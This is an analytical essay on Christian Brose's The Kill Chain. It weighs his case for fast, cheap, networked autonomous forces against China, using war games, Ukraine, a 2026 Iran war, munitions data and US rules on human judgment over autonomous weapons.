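# Christian Brose's The Kill Chain and the case for faster autonomous warfare

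## The book, its author and the meaning of "kill chain"

Christian Brose published *The Kill Chain: Defending America in the Future of High-Tech Warfare* in April 2020. He warns that the United States could lose a war with China because its forces rely on small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft and take too long to find a target, decide what to do about it and strike. He wants to rebuild those forces around large numbers of cheap, networked machines that do much of this work without a person controlling each step.

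Brose wrote speeches for secretaries of state Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice and served on the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, the department's office for long-range strategy. According to the publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Christian Brose*, he then advised Senator John McCain from 2009 to 2015 and ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2018, the youngest person ever to do so. The committee drafts the Senate's version of the yearly law that authorises what the Pentagon may buy and do. According to Hammes (2021), in a review also titled *The Kill Chain*, Brose supervised four of these laws. When the book appeared, he was chief strategy officer of Anduril Industries, a start-up that sells the military the kind of technology he recommends.

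In an interview with Bryan Clark (2020), which the Hudson Institute published as *Transcript*, Brose traced the book to his Senate years. He had become convinced that the country was losing its military edge and that few people around him felt any urgency about it. He was also frustrated that people talked about adding artificial intelligence and autonomous systems to existing equipment and habits, and he heard few concrete ideas about fighting differently.

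Brose first set out his own answer in a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum, in August 2018, and then reworked it as an essay for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Brose, 2019) compared the US military to Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, when Netflix and Amazon were taking away its business. He thought the Pentagon's problem was that it spent its money on better versions of a product that was going out of date, not that it had too little money. More spending of the same sort, he thought, would "simply build more targets for its competitors".

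### Three steps, and some neighbouring terms

Brose writes that nearly everyone in the US military knows the phrase "kill chain" and that few people outside it do. He uses it for a process with three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking an action that achieves an objective. A force closes a kill chain when it completes all three steps against a target before the target moves, hides or strikes. It can also break an enemy's chain, for example by blinding the sensors at its start. Sukman (2021), in another review titled *The Kill Chain*, reads Brose as arguing that wars are decided by the contest to keep one's own chain whole while breaking the enemy's.

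The armed forces usually use a longer sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is, targeting it means choosing a weapon and getting approval, and assessing means checking afterwards whether the attack worked. This list is not standard. Sakata's (2021) notice of the book for a Japanese air force research journal, also titled *The Kill Chain*, cites a Congressional Budget Office version with different steps in a different order.

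Brose's three steps look even more like the loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a contest to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the opponent. One reviewer complains in *observations the kill chain by christian brose* that Brose took the idea from Boyd without crediting him.

| Brose's kill chain | Military targeting sequence | Boyd's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Find, fix, track | Observe, orient |
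| Decide | Target | Decide |
| Act | Engage | Act |
| No separate step | Assess | Observe again |

The targeting sequence resembles Boyd's loop, but it is a procedure for attacking a single target, while the loop describes how a mind or an organisation keeps adjusting to an opponent. "Orient", in which people use experience to interpret what they see, is a very important step in Boyd's loop. Brose folds that step into "understand" and is more interested in which sensor passes what information to whom, and how long it takes.

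A kill chain is a process, and a battle network is the linked sensors, decision-makers and weapons that carry it out. The same network can close thousands of kill chains. Reviewers sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms, as Justin Lynch does in his review for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Brose's definition is unusual mainly for its breadth. The action at the end may kill someone, he writes, but "more often the result is all kinds of non-violent and non-lethal actions", in a passage quoted by The National Interest's *The Book That Reveals Why America Could Lose World War III* (2020). These actions include jamming a radar, breaking into a computer network, or sailing a ship to where an adversary will see it. Brose can therefore use the same terms for everything from a missile strike to a peacetime standoff, and connect the kill chain to deterrence. At an event that Bradford (2021)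 wrote up for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, he said that an opponent who expects to lose the ability to sense, decide and act has less reason to start a war.

Brose's definition is imprecise. It fits almost any purposeful act, which makes it hard to test, and readers have interpreted it quite differently. Hammes reads the kill chain narrowly, as the steps from locating an enemy target to killing it. Sakata suspects that Brose most wanted to speed up the chain in Washington, where Congress and the Pentagon understand a threat, decide and act. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, Mitchell White counted 125 uses of the phrase in the book's roughly 220 pages and thought that Brose never got from the problem to a workable solution.

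Brose's claims about speed depend on the narrow meaning of "kill chain", even though the book defines the term broadly. He told Clark that the Pentagon should hold competitions every year to "reduce the time to close kill chains". That time can be measured for a chain that runs from detection to impact, but not for a naval standoff that lasts months and has no obvious last step.

### One target, from sighting to strike

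Suppose an enemy truck carrying a missile launcher leaves its shelter and fires, and will be gone in fifteen minutes. An American drone films it.

People have to watch the film that the unmanned drone records. Brose told Clark that the US military has tens of thousands of people processing sensor data, so the first delay is the wait for one of them to notice the truck. A second aircraft may have picked up the launcher's radio signals, which would confirm what it is. If that aircraft's system cannot exchange data with the drone's, someone has to read one screen and type into another. Brose once watched a soldier follow twelve chat conversations at once and copy intelligence by hand from one group to the next, a scene that a reader singles out in Goodreads' *The Kill Chain*. That soldier's work was not unusual. AFCEA's *War Is Fought in Chat Rooms* (2012) reports that a Marine colonel back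 from Afghanistan told a conference audience that "war is fought on chat", including requests for artillery and air strikes.

Then someone must work out exactly where the truck is. PopMatters' *'The Kill Chain'* reports that a veteran told Brose his unit often got its best fix on a target from Google Maps.

The decision adds a further delay. The officer who can approve a strike may be in a combined air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air war for a whole region, and has other targets waiting for review. A paper from the Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank, argues that the US military had become very good at observing and orienting, and that the volume of information now threatened to overwhelm the few people at the centre who decide. Referring each decision to them takes time, loses local context and gives an enemy obvious communication links to cut.

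After approval, an officer reads the coordinates over a radio to a weapon crew, who enter them by hand. If the truck has moved in the meantime, the process starts again. These delays do not depend on the missile's speed.

These stories are anecdotes, and none includes a measurement of the minutes lost. But they agree with one another, and the problem seems to have continued since the events in the book. In *Talking to Ourselves*, a participant in a recent large exercise describes sensors everywhere and soldiers relaying the sensors' findings by voice radio, grids drawn on paper maps and photographs of screens.

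Brose draws a contrast with the Russian forces that fought in eastern Ukraine from 2014. In the essay he wrote that they had cut the time between a drone first spotting Ukrainian troops and a rocket barrage to "mere minutes". PopMatters retells a grimmer case from the book, in which a Ukrainian commander rang his mother back and the Russians, who had his number, located the phone and killed him within seconds. This is probably the fastest case Brose could find and not a typical one. It is useful because the Russians gained their speed from the links between their equipment. As Hammes points out, they connected old artillery to new drones and mobile phones.

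### Why Brose counts kill chains and not platforms

A platform is a large vehicle that carries sensors or weapons, such as a ship, an aircraft or a tank. The Pentagon plans, budgets and argues in terms of platforms, and Brose thinks this leads it to measure the wrong thing. His favourite comparison is *Moneyball*, Michael Lewis's book about baseball teams that learned to pay for whatever produced runs instead of paying for famous players. At the CNA event that Bradford reports, Brose said of the team's goal, "It's to buy wins". In the 2019 essay he described the equivalent military goal as "not to buy more individual platforms but to buy faster kill chains".

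A modern fighter can close a kill chain alone, since it carries the radar that finds the target, the pilot who decides and the missile that strikes. Sakata notes that Brose regards such a self-contained chain as fragile, because one hit removes every step at once. If the same steps are spread over many machines, the enemy has to destroy many machines, but it also matters much more whether those machines can communicate. Cook's "The Kill Chain" (2020), in the *Naval War College Review*, therefore sums up the argument as a move from hardware to software. Brose expects the new technology to help most early in the chain, in sensing and deciding, and less in the final strike.

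Applied strictly, this standard does not favour robots. Brose acknowledged this to Clark, saying that the best battle network "could be all legacy systems used in new ways", or a mixture, or entirely new. If an old bomber with a better data link closes the kill chain faster than a swarm of drones, the Pentagon should buy the data link. Yet Brose had already declared in the essay that a force of a few large, expensive, heavily manned systems would not survive on future battlefields. That claim is separate from the Moneyball argument. It concerns how easily an enemy can find and destroy such systems, and it needs its own evidence.

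The baseball comparison also has a weakness. A team plays 162 games a season and quickly finds out whether its new statistics predict wins, but the United States has never fought a war against modern China, so the Pentagon would have to judge its kill chains by exercises and war games. And winning the engagements may not win the war. Lynch objects that Brose confuses combat with war. He argues that if the Pentagon had built Brose's force in the 1990s, it might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army even faster in 2003 and then made exactly the same political mistakes. Brose's measure helps in choosing between weapons, but not in deciding whether destroying a given target serves any purpose.

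### Thirty years of the same forecast

Brose acknowledges that others had said most of this before him. The idea goes back to Soviet officers of the 1970s, who expected new sensors and precise long-range weapons to transform war. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small internal think tank, recalls in his foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, that he had followed their writings. That volume reissued the assessment in which Krepinevich (1992), then an army officer on Marshall's staff, told the Pentagon's leaders that such a revolution was in its early stages.

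Brose opens the book with a report that Marshall finished in 1993. Its central idea was the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a Soviet term for a network that joins sensors to distant precision weapons to shorten the kill chain. Sakata summarises Brose's account of what followed. Marshall warned that such networks would make many traditional weapons vulnerable or obsolete, and that buying the technology would achieve little unless the services also changed how they organised and fought. From 1999 his office ran a series of war games set around 2025 to 2030 against an unnamed "peer", which the players understood to be China. In the 2001 results, China found American forces quickly and destroyed them from long range. Donald Rumsfeld, the new defence secretary, set out to act on this, but after the attacks of 11 September the Pentagon turned to fighting terrorists while China studied how the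 Americans fought.

The label changed from "network-centric warfare" in the 1990s to "transformation" under Rumsfeld and then, from 2014, to the "third offset strategy", a plan to make up for rivals' growing strength with new technology. Brose told Clark that rereading all this was eye-opening because so much of it sounded like what people were saying in 2020.

American University's *Book Review* praises the "stunning accuracy" of Marshall's forecast, citing Russia's 2014 campaign as proof. *Precision Strike*, from CSBA, a Washington think tank that specialises in defence planning, is more critical. It notes that many analysts of the 1990s assumed other countries would soon copy American precision weapons and that advanced armies would duel at long range, which did not happen as they expected. Both judgements can be right, because Marshall never said the change would be quick. In testimony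 that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* reported in 1995, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose staff Brose later ran, that it would take "the next twenty to fifty years". That timetable put the revolution between 2015 and 2045, and Brose's complaint is about the preparation for it rather than the forecast.

In the essay, Brose blames Washington for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong things, namely newer versions of old platforms and technological leaps that failed. His explanation is incomplete, because the Pentagon also spent heavily on networks and failed at that. Sukman cites Future Combat Systems, the army's attempt to build a whole family of networked vehicles at once, as a warning against moving too fast. Wong (2020), in *Book Review*, describes a tactical radio meant to carry data between units. The military spent $6 billion on it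 between 1996 and 2011, then cancelled it without getting a single radio. Harris Communications, which had lost the contract, spent $200 million of its own money on a less ambitious design. It had a working radio by 2008, which the army and the Marine Corps adopted as their standard.

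## Why Brose thinks speed and numbers would decide a war with China

Brose argues that China can break American kill chains, that the side that closes more kill chains faster will win a war between the two countries, and that large numbers of cheap autonomous machines will close them better than a few costly platforms. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

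### How China would break the chain

China's doctrine is called systems destruction warfare. In *Moneyball Military*, a 2023 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Brose describes it as a systematic effort to stop the United States from understanding, deciding and acting, the three steps of his kill chain. He writes that China has been buying the equipment for this since the 1990s. Antisatellite weapons would deny American forces the use of space. Cyberattacks would hamper them from mobilisation at home to resupply in combat. A network of Chinese sensors would find American bases, ships and aircraft, and ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles would hit them.

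American forces are especially exposed to this because they have few platforms, and each depends on bases, fuel, satellites and radio links that planners long assumed no enemy could take away. A fully armed fighter is little use if its runway is cratered or nobody can tell the pilot where the target is.

Having the equipment doesn't mean China would use it well. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Mark Cancian and Park point out that China has no recent combat experience and did badly in its last war, against Vietnam in 1979. They think this may help to deter Beijing for a while. Brose answers that Western analysts overrated the Russian army before 2022 because they missed its corruption and incompetence, and that they could now underrate China's. That is a good reason for caution, but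 it is little evidence of how Chinese forces would perform.

### The war games

Brose writes in the introduction that in a decade of American war games against China, "we have lost almost every single time". Hammes quotes the line and presents it as an insider's deliberate attempt to shock. Mitchell White, in his review for The Strategy Bridge, traces the alarm to a series of 2017 games that the United States lost to both Russia and China.

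Outsiders cannot check Brose's claim about lost war games, because the Pentagon keeps such games secret. They do not know how many games he had in mind, what the scenarios were or what counted as losing. Brose was in a position to know the results, and there is no particular reason to doubt his honesty. But planners often make the conditions hard on purpose to find weaknesses, so a run of losses cannot be read as the odds of losing a real war.

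One published war game came out differently. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 for CSIS. They ran the game 24 times with different assumptions, such as whether Japan let American aircraft fight from its bases and whether a particular American cruise missile could hit ships. China won when Taiwan fought alone, but in most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, losing dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops.

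The two sets of games may have used different scenarios and different definitions of defeat, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The CSIS results support Brose on how vulnerable American ships and air bases are, and on ammunition, because the Americans used up their best anti-ship missile within about a week. They give less support to his view of what would win the war, because much of the damage to the Chinese fleet came from expensive long-range missiles that old bombers launched from a safe distance.

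### When a faster decision matters

According to Hammes, the book's central thesis is that the side with the fastest and most effective kill chain will win a modern war. Suppose a missile launcher parks for 20 minutes, fires and drives off. The force hunting it needs 5 minutes to find and identify it, 25 to decide what to do, and 10 to get a weapon there, so the launcher is gone before the weapon arrives.

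| Minutes | Slow decision | Fast decision | Instant decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Striking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 17 | 15 |
| Result | Launcher escapes | Launcher hit | Launcher hit |

With the slow decision, the weapon lands 20 minutes after the launcher has gone. Cutting the decision to 2 minutes gets the weapon there with 3 minutes to spare. Cutting the last 2 minutes gains nothing against this target, because any decision of less than 5 minutes would have worked. A person could use the extra time to check that the truck is a launcher.

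If the launcher stays for only 12 minutes, deciding faster will not help, because sensing and flight alone take 15. The force needs a faster missile, or one launched from closer. Against a runway, which does not move, the slow chain does about as well as the fast one.

The case for going even faster is stronger when many targets appear at once. An officer who spends 25 minutes on each decision gets through two or three an hour, while one who spends 2 minutes gets through 30. Brose's wish to have one person command many machines makes most sense in this situation. But past a certain point, more speed mostly uses up missiles sooner, since a force that fires one missile at each of 30 targets an hour will have fired 1,000 in about a day and a half.

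Lynch's objection that Brose confuses combat with war applies however fast the kill chain is. In his Modern War Institute review, Lynch blames the same confusion for some of America's struggles in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Brose could reply that Taiwan is a special case, because if China's aim is to land an army, sinking the ships that carry it comes close to achieving America's aim. That reply is weaker if China imposes a blockade instead, or keeps fighting after losing its first fleet.

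The 2026 war with Iran gives Lynch some support. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets during Operation Epic Fury in the 39 days before the ceasefire. Few campaigns can have completed so many kill chains so quickly. Yet Brose himself said in June that "Iran's still in the fight", as quoted in Stassis's *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (2026).

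Hammes's broader complaint is that the book looks almost exclusively at the kill chain and passes over strategy, resources, operational concepts and training, all of which have decided wars. Brose has since conceded some of this. In an April interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said that Ukraine had not shown tanks to be obsolete and had arguably shown that the Russians were very bad at using them, which is a point about training and planning. He has also changed what he means by speed. In ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not*, a 2025 interview, he described the pace at which a military learns, adapts and fields new equipment as "the whole game". He expects a war with China to be long, with heavy American losses that industry would have to replace. In such a war, saving a few minutes on each strike would probably matter less than how many months it takes to redesign a drone.

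### Cheap machines against costly targets

Brose's argument for numbers begins with the cost exchange, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends or loses because of it. *America Must Prepare to Face the Foes of the Future* (Brose, 2025) points to two raids in June 2025. Ukraine used drones to strike bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, and Israel attacked targets in Iran with drones built from smuggled parts. In both cases, he wrote, cheap autonomous systems damaged hardware that cost orders of magnitude more and was effectively irreplaceable.

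Cost also favors the attacker, even when the defender hits the target. CSIS reports that American and Gulf forces lacked enough cheap interceptors in the Iran war and shot down some Iranian drones with air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each. The American copy of the Iranian Shaheed drone costs $35,000. If the original costs about the same, each of those missiles cost nearly thirty times as much as the drone it destroyed. Firing one is still worthwhile if the drone would otherwise hit a radar or a barracks, but no defender can keep doing so for long.

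Brose expects several other advantages from what he calls a "Moneyball Military". Large numbers of machines would give China far more targets than its sensors and missiles were built to handle, and no single machine would be worth an expensive missile. The United States could also give them to allies, including Taiwan, more easily than it could give them a destroyer, and factories could replace those that were lost. Brose compares production of the Air Force's extended-range JASSM, a stealthy air-launched cruise missile, with that of Tesla cars. In 2022 the missile was being made at 525 a year for $1.35 million each, while a Tesla factory turns out 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at $37,000 each. The comparison is rather loose, since a car does not have to evade air defences or carry a warhead, and Tesla's cars are cheap largely because it makes so many.

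Price per weapon also flatters the drone. The CSIS figures allow a comparison by the weight of explosive delivered:

| Weapon | Price | Payload | Price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM cruise missile | $2.6 million | 1,000 lb | $2,600 |
| LUCAS, the copied Shaheed | $35,000 | 40 lb | $875 |
| Guided bomb | Under $100,000 | 1,000 lb | Under $100 |

A JASSM costs as much as 74 LUCAS drones, but per pound of warhead the drone is only about three times cheaper. Its 40-pound warhead is plenty for a parked aircraft or a radar, but may be useless against a concrete shelter, however many drones are fired. The guided bomb is by far the best value if a pilot can survive getting close enough to drop it.

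### Defense without dominance

In a chapter titled "Defense Without Dominance", Brose sets the limited aim of denying dominance to China. He does not promise that the new force would restore the supremacy the United States enjoyed after the Cold War. As Hammes summarises it, the United States could expect only parity even after building that force and moving more of it to Asia, but Brose thinks parity would be enough to deter an attack.

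Brose's reasoning depends on his claim in the 2023 essay that cheap sensors and precise weapons now favour the side that waits over the side that has to move. This puts an American fleet crossing the Pacific at a disadvantage, but also a Chinese fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait. If each side can stop the other from advancing, Taiwan keeps its current status.

This works only if the defenders are already there. Brose writes that the United States must place nearly all the forces it would need where the war might occur, and eventually factories as well, so that it can replace losses quickly. White thinks this requirement undoes Brose's argument. He sees it as the same kind of build-up that preceded the 1991 Gulf War, which needs either a large permanent presence or well-protected transport across an ocean. Fixed bases and factories near China would also need protection, and White argues that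 protecting them takes dominance of the surrounding land, air and networks, which Brose says he can do without. The book has no chapter on how to arrange any of this with allies.

Geography supports White's argument. LUCAS has a range of roughly 500 miles, so it could reach Taiwan from Okinawa but not from Guam, which is about 1,700 miles away. Cheap weapons tend to have short ranges, so a cheaper force has to be based closer to Chinese missiles and depends more on the consent of Japan or the Philippines. Brose's company, Anduril, has built its largest factory in Ohio, and he told ChinaTalk that an inland site there is hard for an enemy to bomb. He also said that Anduril is setting up operations in allied countries, which partly carries out the book's plan.

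White's other objection is that the words "cyber security" never appear together in the book. Brose does discuss cyber weapons, as Hammes notes, and in 2023 he put cybersecurity on his list of things to buy. But the omission matters more for his design than for most. If a piloted fighter loses its data link, the pilot can still fly it, whereas thousands of cheap machines that share one network, and probably a lot of the same software, could all fail from the same flaw.

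### What Ukraine does and does not prove

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones used in large numbers. In 2023, Brose cited an estimate that Ukraine might be losing 10,000 of them a month, and he credited such systems with helping Ukraine's smaller army wear down more than half of Russia's combat power in eighteen months.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, disputed the wider conclusion that year in *Back in the Trenches*. He compared losses in Ukraine with those of earlier wars and found them heavy but not unprecedented. Germany lost more tanks during 1943 than it had owned when the year began. He also noted that the same weapons produced quick breakthroughs against thin or badly prepared defences and stalemate against deep ones. He concluded that cover, dispersal and the skill with which troops combine their weapons still explain most of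 what happens in battle, and that drones have changed war incrementally.

Brose replied to such arguments that if sceptics have to reach back to the First World War for a comparison, the near future will be far worse than anything the American military has recently known. This is a fair point about American readiness, but it does not rebut Biddle, who never said that the old kind of war was mild. Their views are closer than they look, because Brose also described the change as an "evolutionary interplay" of old and new weapons. Biddle wrote before either side made drones by the million, so his figures may understate their effect now.

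Not much of Ukraine's equipment would be useful in the Pacific. CSIS puts the range of the small piloted drones that dominate the front at about 20 miles and judged them no use against Iran. The Taiwan Strait is around 100 miles wide. In the June 2025 raids, Ukraine overcame the short range by smuggling drones close to their targets, which is hard to repeat against a fleet at sea. Brose accepts this. He told the Hoover Institution that the Ukrainians build what is right for their own fight, and that others should copy their habit of making simple things quickly and then changing them.

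### What the Iran war used up

The conflict with Iran tested the other half of Brose's argument, that America's best weapons are too few and too slow to replace. Stassis quotes Brose as saying that American forces "shot eight to 10 years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks". The Tomahawk is the Navy's long-range cruise missile for striking land targets.

Brose's figure holds up if "production" means what the Pentagon bought. CSIS cites press reports of more than 850 Tomahawks fired in the first month and more than 1,000 by the ceasefire. Cancian and Park put average purchases over the past decade at 86 a year, so the first month used about ten years of purchases. They put the recent rate of manufacture at just under 200 a year, which would make it a little over four years' worth. *America's Systemic Munitions Shortfall* (Schneider and Deptula, 2026) gives a rate of roughly 60 a year, which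 would make it fourteen. Brose's figure falls within that range, and the shortfall is large by any of these measures. Cancian and Park expect the Navy to need until late 2030 to replace what it fired.

In an article published four days before the war, Brose wrote that spending on JASSM had doubled between the 2016 and 2026 budgets while production rose by only 14 percent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Munitions Gets Big Boost from Reconciliation*, the Air Force planned to buy 389 of the missiles in 2026 for $1 billion. If that is 14 percent more than in 2016, the earlier order was about 341, so Brose seems to be comparing orders in those two years rather than factory output. Orders were much higher in between. Brose himself had given 525 for 2022, and Cancian and Park report an average of nearly 500 a year over the decade, with the production line apparently already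 at its surge rate. His complaint about price is better supported, because if spending doubled for 14 percent more missiles, each one costs about 75 percent more, before inflation.

The two missiles' stocks also recovered at different rates after the war, which complicates Brose's explanation. He blames designs full of bespoke and obsolete parts that specialists assemble almost by hand, and JASSM is one of his examples. American forces fired about 1,100 JASSMs, yet Cancian and Park expect those stocks to recover within months to a year, because the Air Force had ordered the missile steadily and many were already on the way. They attribute the Tomahawk's slow recovery to years of small orders. Brose does say that the Pentagon took money from its munitions budget to pay for ships and aircraft, and this evidence suggests that habit did at least as much harm as the designs.

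American forces did not run out of weapons in Iran. Once they had destroyed much of the air defence system, they switched to short-range bombs, which hit most of the targets. Even if every Tomahawk and JASSM hit a separate target, together they account for only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets. The campaign therefore relied mainly on large numbers of cheap weapons, as Brose would have predicted, but expensive missiles were needed first to weaken the air defences, and crewed aircraft dropped many of the bombs. LUCAS drones played a small part because there were too few of them.

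China's air defences are much stronger than Iran's, so the switch to cheap bombs might come late or never. This is the best argument for the cheap, long-range weapons Brose now recommends. The Council on Foreign Relations, which has no company to promote, reaches a similar view in *Out of Ammo* (2026). It calls for "precise mass at scale" but holds that submarines, fighters and high-end missiles remain relevant. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) warns against rushing into a drone-heavy strategy, but welcomes the Pentagon's agreements to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), from the Washington think tank JINSA, estimates that even with full funding, stocks of four key missiles would take 3.5 to 6 years to reach the level that American strategy requires.

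### From replacing platforms to a high-low mix

Brose now argues for a high-low mix, a force that combines many cheaper weapons with a few that he calls exquisite, meaning sophisticated, scarce and slow to build. He told the Hoover Institution that the United States should buy more Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles and add a large stock of simple missiles that commanders can fire "with less regret". Commanders would often fire both kinds together.

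A hypothetical example shows the appeal. The $26 million that buys ten JASSMs could instead buy five JASSMs and about 370 LUCAS drones. A defender with 40 interceptors could fire them all at the drones and have none left for the missiles, or save them for the missiles and let hundreds of small warheads through. This assumes that the slow drones and fast missiles arrive together, and that the defender has no cheap guns or jammers to use against the drones. No one tried an attack like this at that scale in Iran.

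This departs from some parts of the book more than others. Brose's Moneyball test always left room for old systems, but his 2019 forecast about large, costly platforms left much less, and Hammes got the impression from the book that new technology was making American platforms obsolete. By 2023 Brose was writing that tanks and aircraft were not obsolete and that some traditional platforms would endure. In 2026 he warned against throwing "the baby out with the bathwater". Anduril sells the cheap half of the mix, and the new position is easier to sell to a Pentagon that intends to keep its carriers.

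His views on money have changed more. He once blamed the Pentagon's choices rather than the size of its budget. He now says it will need larger budgets for a time to buy old and new systems together, because in his experience new programmes lose out whenever money is short.

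## How much of the decision to kill Brose would give to machines

A force of thousands of cheap machines cannot have a crew for each one, so Brose has to say which decisions the machines would make themselves. His formula in the book is "human command, machine control", meaning that people set the goals and limits and machines carry out the tasks. He credits the phrase to Dan Patt and to Bryan Clark, his Hudson Institute interviewer.

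Brose told Clark that he dislikes the Pentagon's usual term, "manned/unmanned teaming", because it makes the person and the machine sound like equals. He sees autonomy as a relationship in which a person delegates a task, and he thinks officers should delegate to machines much as they do to junior soldiers. Suppose a captain has to stop landing craft from crossing a strait. She marks out an area of water, sets the hours and lists the types of vessel her drones may attack. Engineers have trained the drones to recognise those vessels, and crews have tested them in exercises. If the tests went well, she has grounds to trust the drones, and she can command fifty of them without steering any.

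This would reverse present practice. Brose said that today's unmanned aircraft are "pretty exquisitely manned", because each one occupies many people on the ground. Anduril's own robotic fighter is a more modest step. In a New York Times interview with Douthat (2026), *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, Brose described one pilot flying with three to five robotic wingmen. He wants that pilot in the air nearby because an enemy can jam long-distance links and because he thinks using the technology ethically requires it.

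The comparison with junior soldiers only goes so far. A soldier who trained on one range can usually cope with another, can question an order that makes no sense, and can stand trial for a crime. The formula also leaves open who picks the individual target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes three arrangements, and the captain's drones could work under any of them:

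| Arrangement | Who selects the target | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | A person | Chooses the target or group of targets |
| Supervised ("on the loop") | The machine | Watches and can stop the attack |
| Fully autonomous ("out of the loop") | The machine | None needed after switching it on |

### Better than a person under stress

According to Hammes, Brose would require an autonomous weapon to make such decisions better than people do under the stress of combat, but not perfectly. This standard is reasonable in principle, because frightened and exhausted people shoot at the wrong things, and banning any machine that ever errs would leave those mistakes in place.

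It is hard to show that a weapon meets the standard. Testers would first have to measure how often soldiers make mistakes when given the same targets and sensor pictures as the weapon, under something like the fear they would feel in combat. They would also have to count wrongful attacks separately from missed enemies, because a machine that fires at everything scores 95% if 95 of every 100 vehicles in the test belong to the enemy. To be 95% confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 100, they would need about 300 trials in a row without an error, repeated for each kind of terrain and target.

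Even a fair comparison of error rates misses the effect of pace, as an invented example shows:

| Force | Strikes a day | Correct identification | Errors a day | Errors in 1,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 1 | 100 |
| Faster, equally accurate | 100 | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| Faster and more accurate | 100 | 95% | 5 | 50 |
| Faster, with errors held at one a day | 100 | 99% | 1 | 10 |

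The force that is right 95% of the time passes Brose's test, yet it makes five mistakes a day where people made one. Whether it does more harm overall depends on how many targets the war involves. If commanders would strike the same 1,000 targets at either pace, the machine halves the number of errors, but if the faster pace leads them to strike more targets, the number may rise. Because Brose wants speed partly so that American forces can strike more targets, the risk of more errors deserves a good deal of weight.

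### The limits Brose proposed in 2026

Brose was more specific with Douthat. He would set a far higher bar for a machine sent out to hunt targets than for one that defends a base. A defensive system may have only seconds to stop a missile, and the people under attack may die if it waits for them to decide.

He would also delegate more inside declared war zones, which he called "areas of active hostilities". The military would warn fishermen, merchant ships and airliners to stay away, so it could rely more on machines with less risk of killing civilians. This makes some sense on the open sea but works much less well in a town, where many people cannot leave and the law of war protects civilians who stay.

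Brose thinks that the laws, policies and doctrine built up over centuries can govern autonomous weapons as they governed earlier ones, and he sees no need for new principles. He finds the ethical debate "unsophisticated and stale", with one side arguing that America must copy whatever its adversaries do and the other wanting an outright ban.

Brose also doesn't think suppliers should have a say in how the government uses what they sell. He thinks a company that objects should decline the work, and he considers that an ethically respectable choice. He gave Anthropic as an example of a company that got this wrong, but added that there was "plenty of blame to go around". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons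 and for domestic mass surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it.

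Brose has a good democratic argument here, since voters can remove a president but not Anduril's board. But ordering other firms to shun Anthropic goes well beyond refusing it a veto. The Pentagon's own safeguards also matter more if suppliers have no say, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that it was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

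### What American policy allows

When Douthat asked what the Pentagon permits, Brose said that what the policy leaves out matters more: "It doesn't say you're not allowed to automate the kill chain." He is right. The policy is Directive 3000.09. The version in force when he spoke, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Primer explains that a human decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough, even without manual control.

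Brose mentioned that new weapons are tested, but he did not describe the directive's main hurdle. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they reach the troops. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions from a person. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

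Brose's distinction between attack and defence already appears in the directive. A supervised system that protects a base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack is exempt from the senior review, as long as it fires at objects such as missiles and drones, not people. Much of Anduril's air defence work probably falls under this exemption.

It is hard to know how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet needed one. Part of the difficulty is how weapons are categorized. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because, under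 doctrine and policy, troops are supposed to use them only in that way. A commander under pressure could let such a weapon operate fully autonomously without modifying it.

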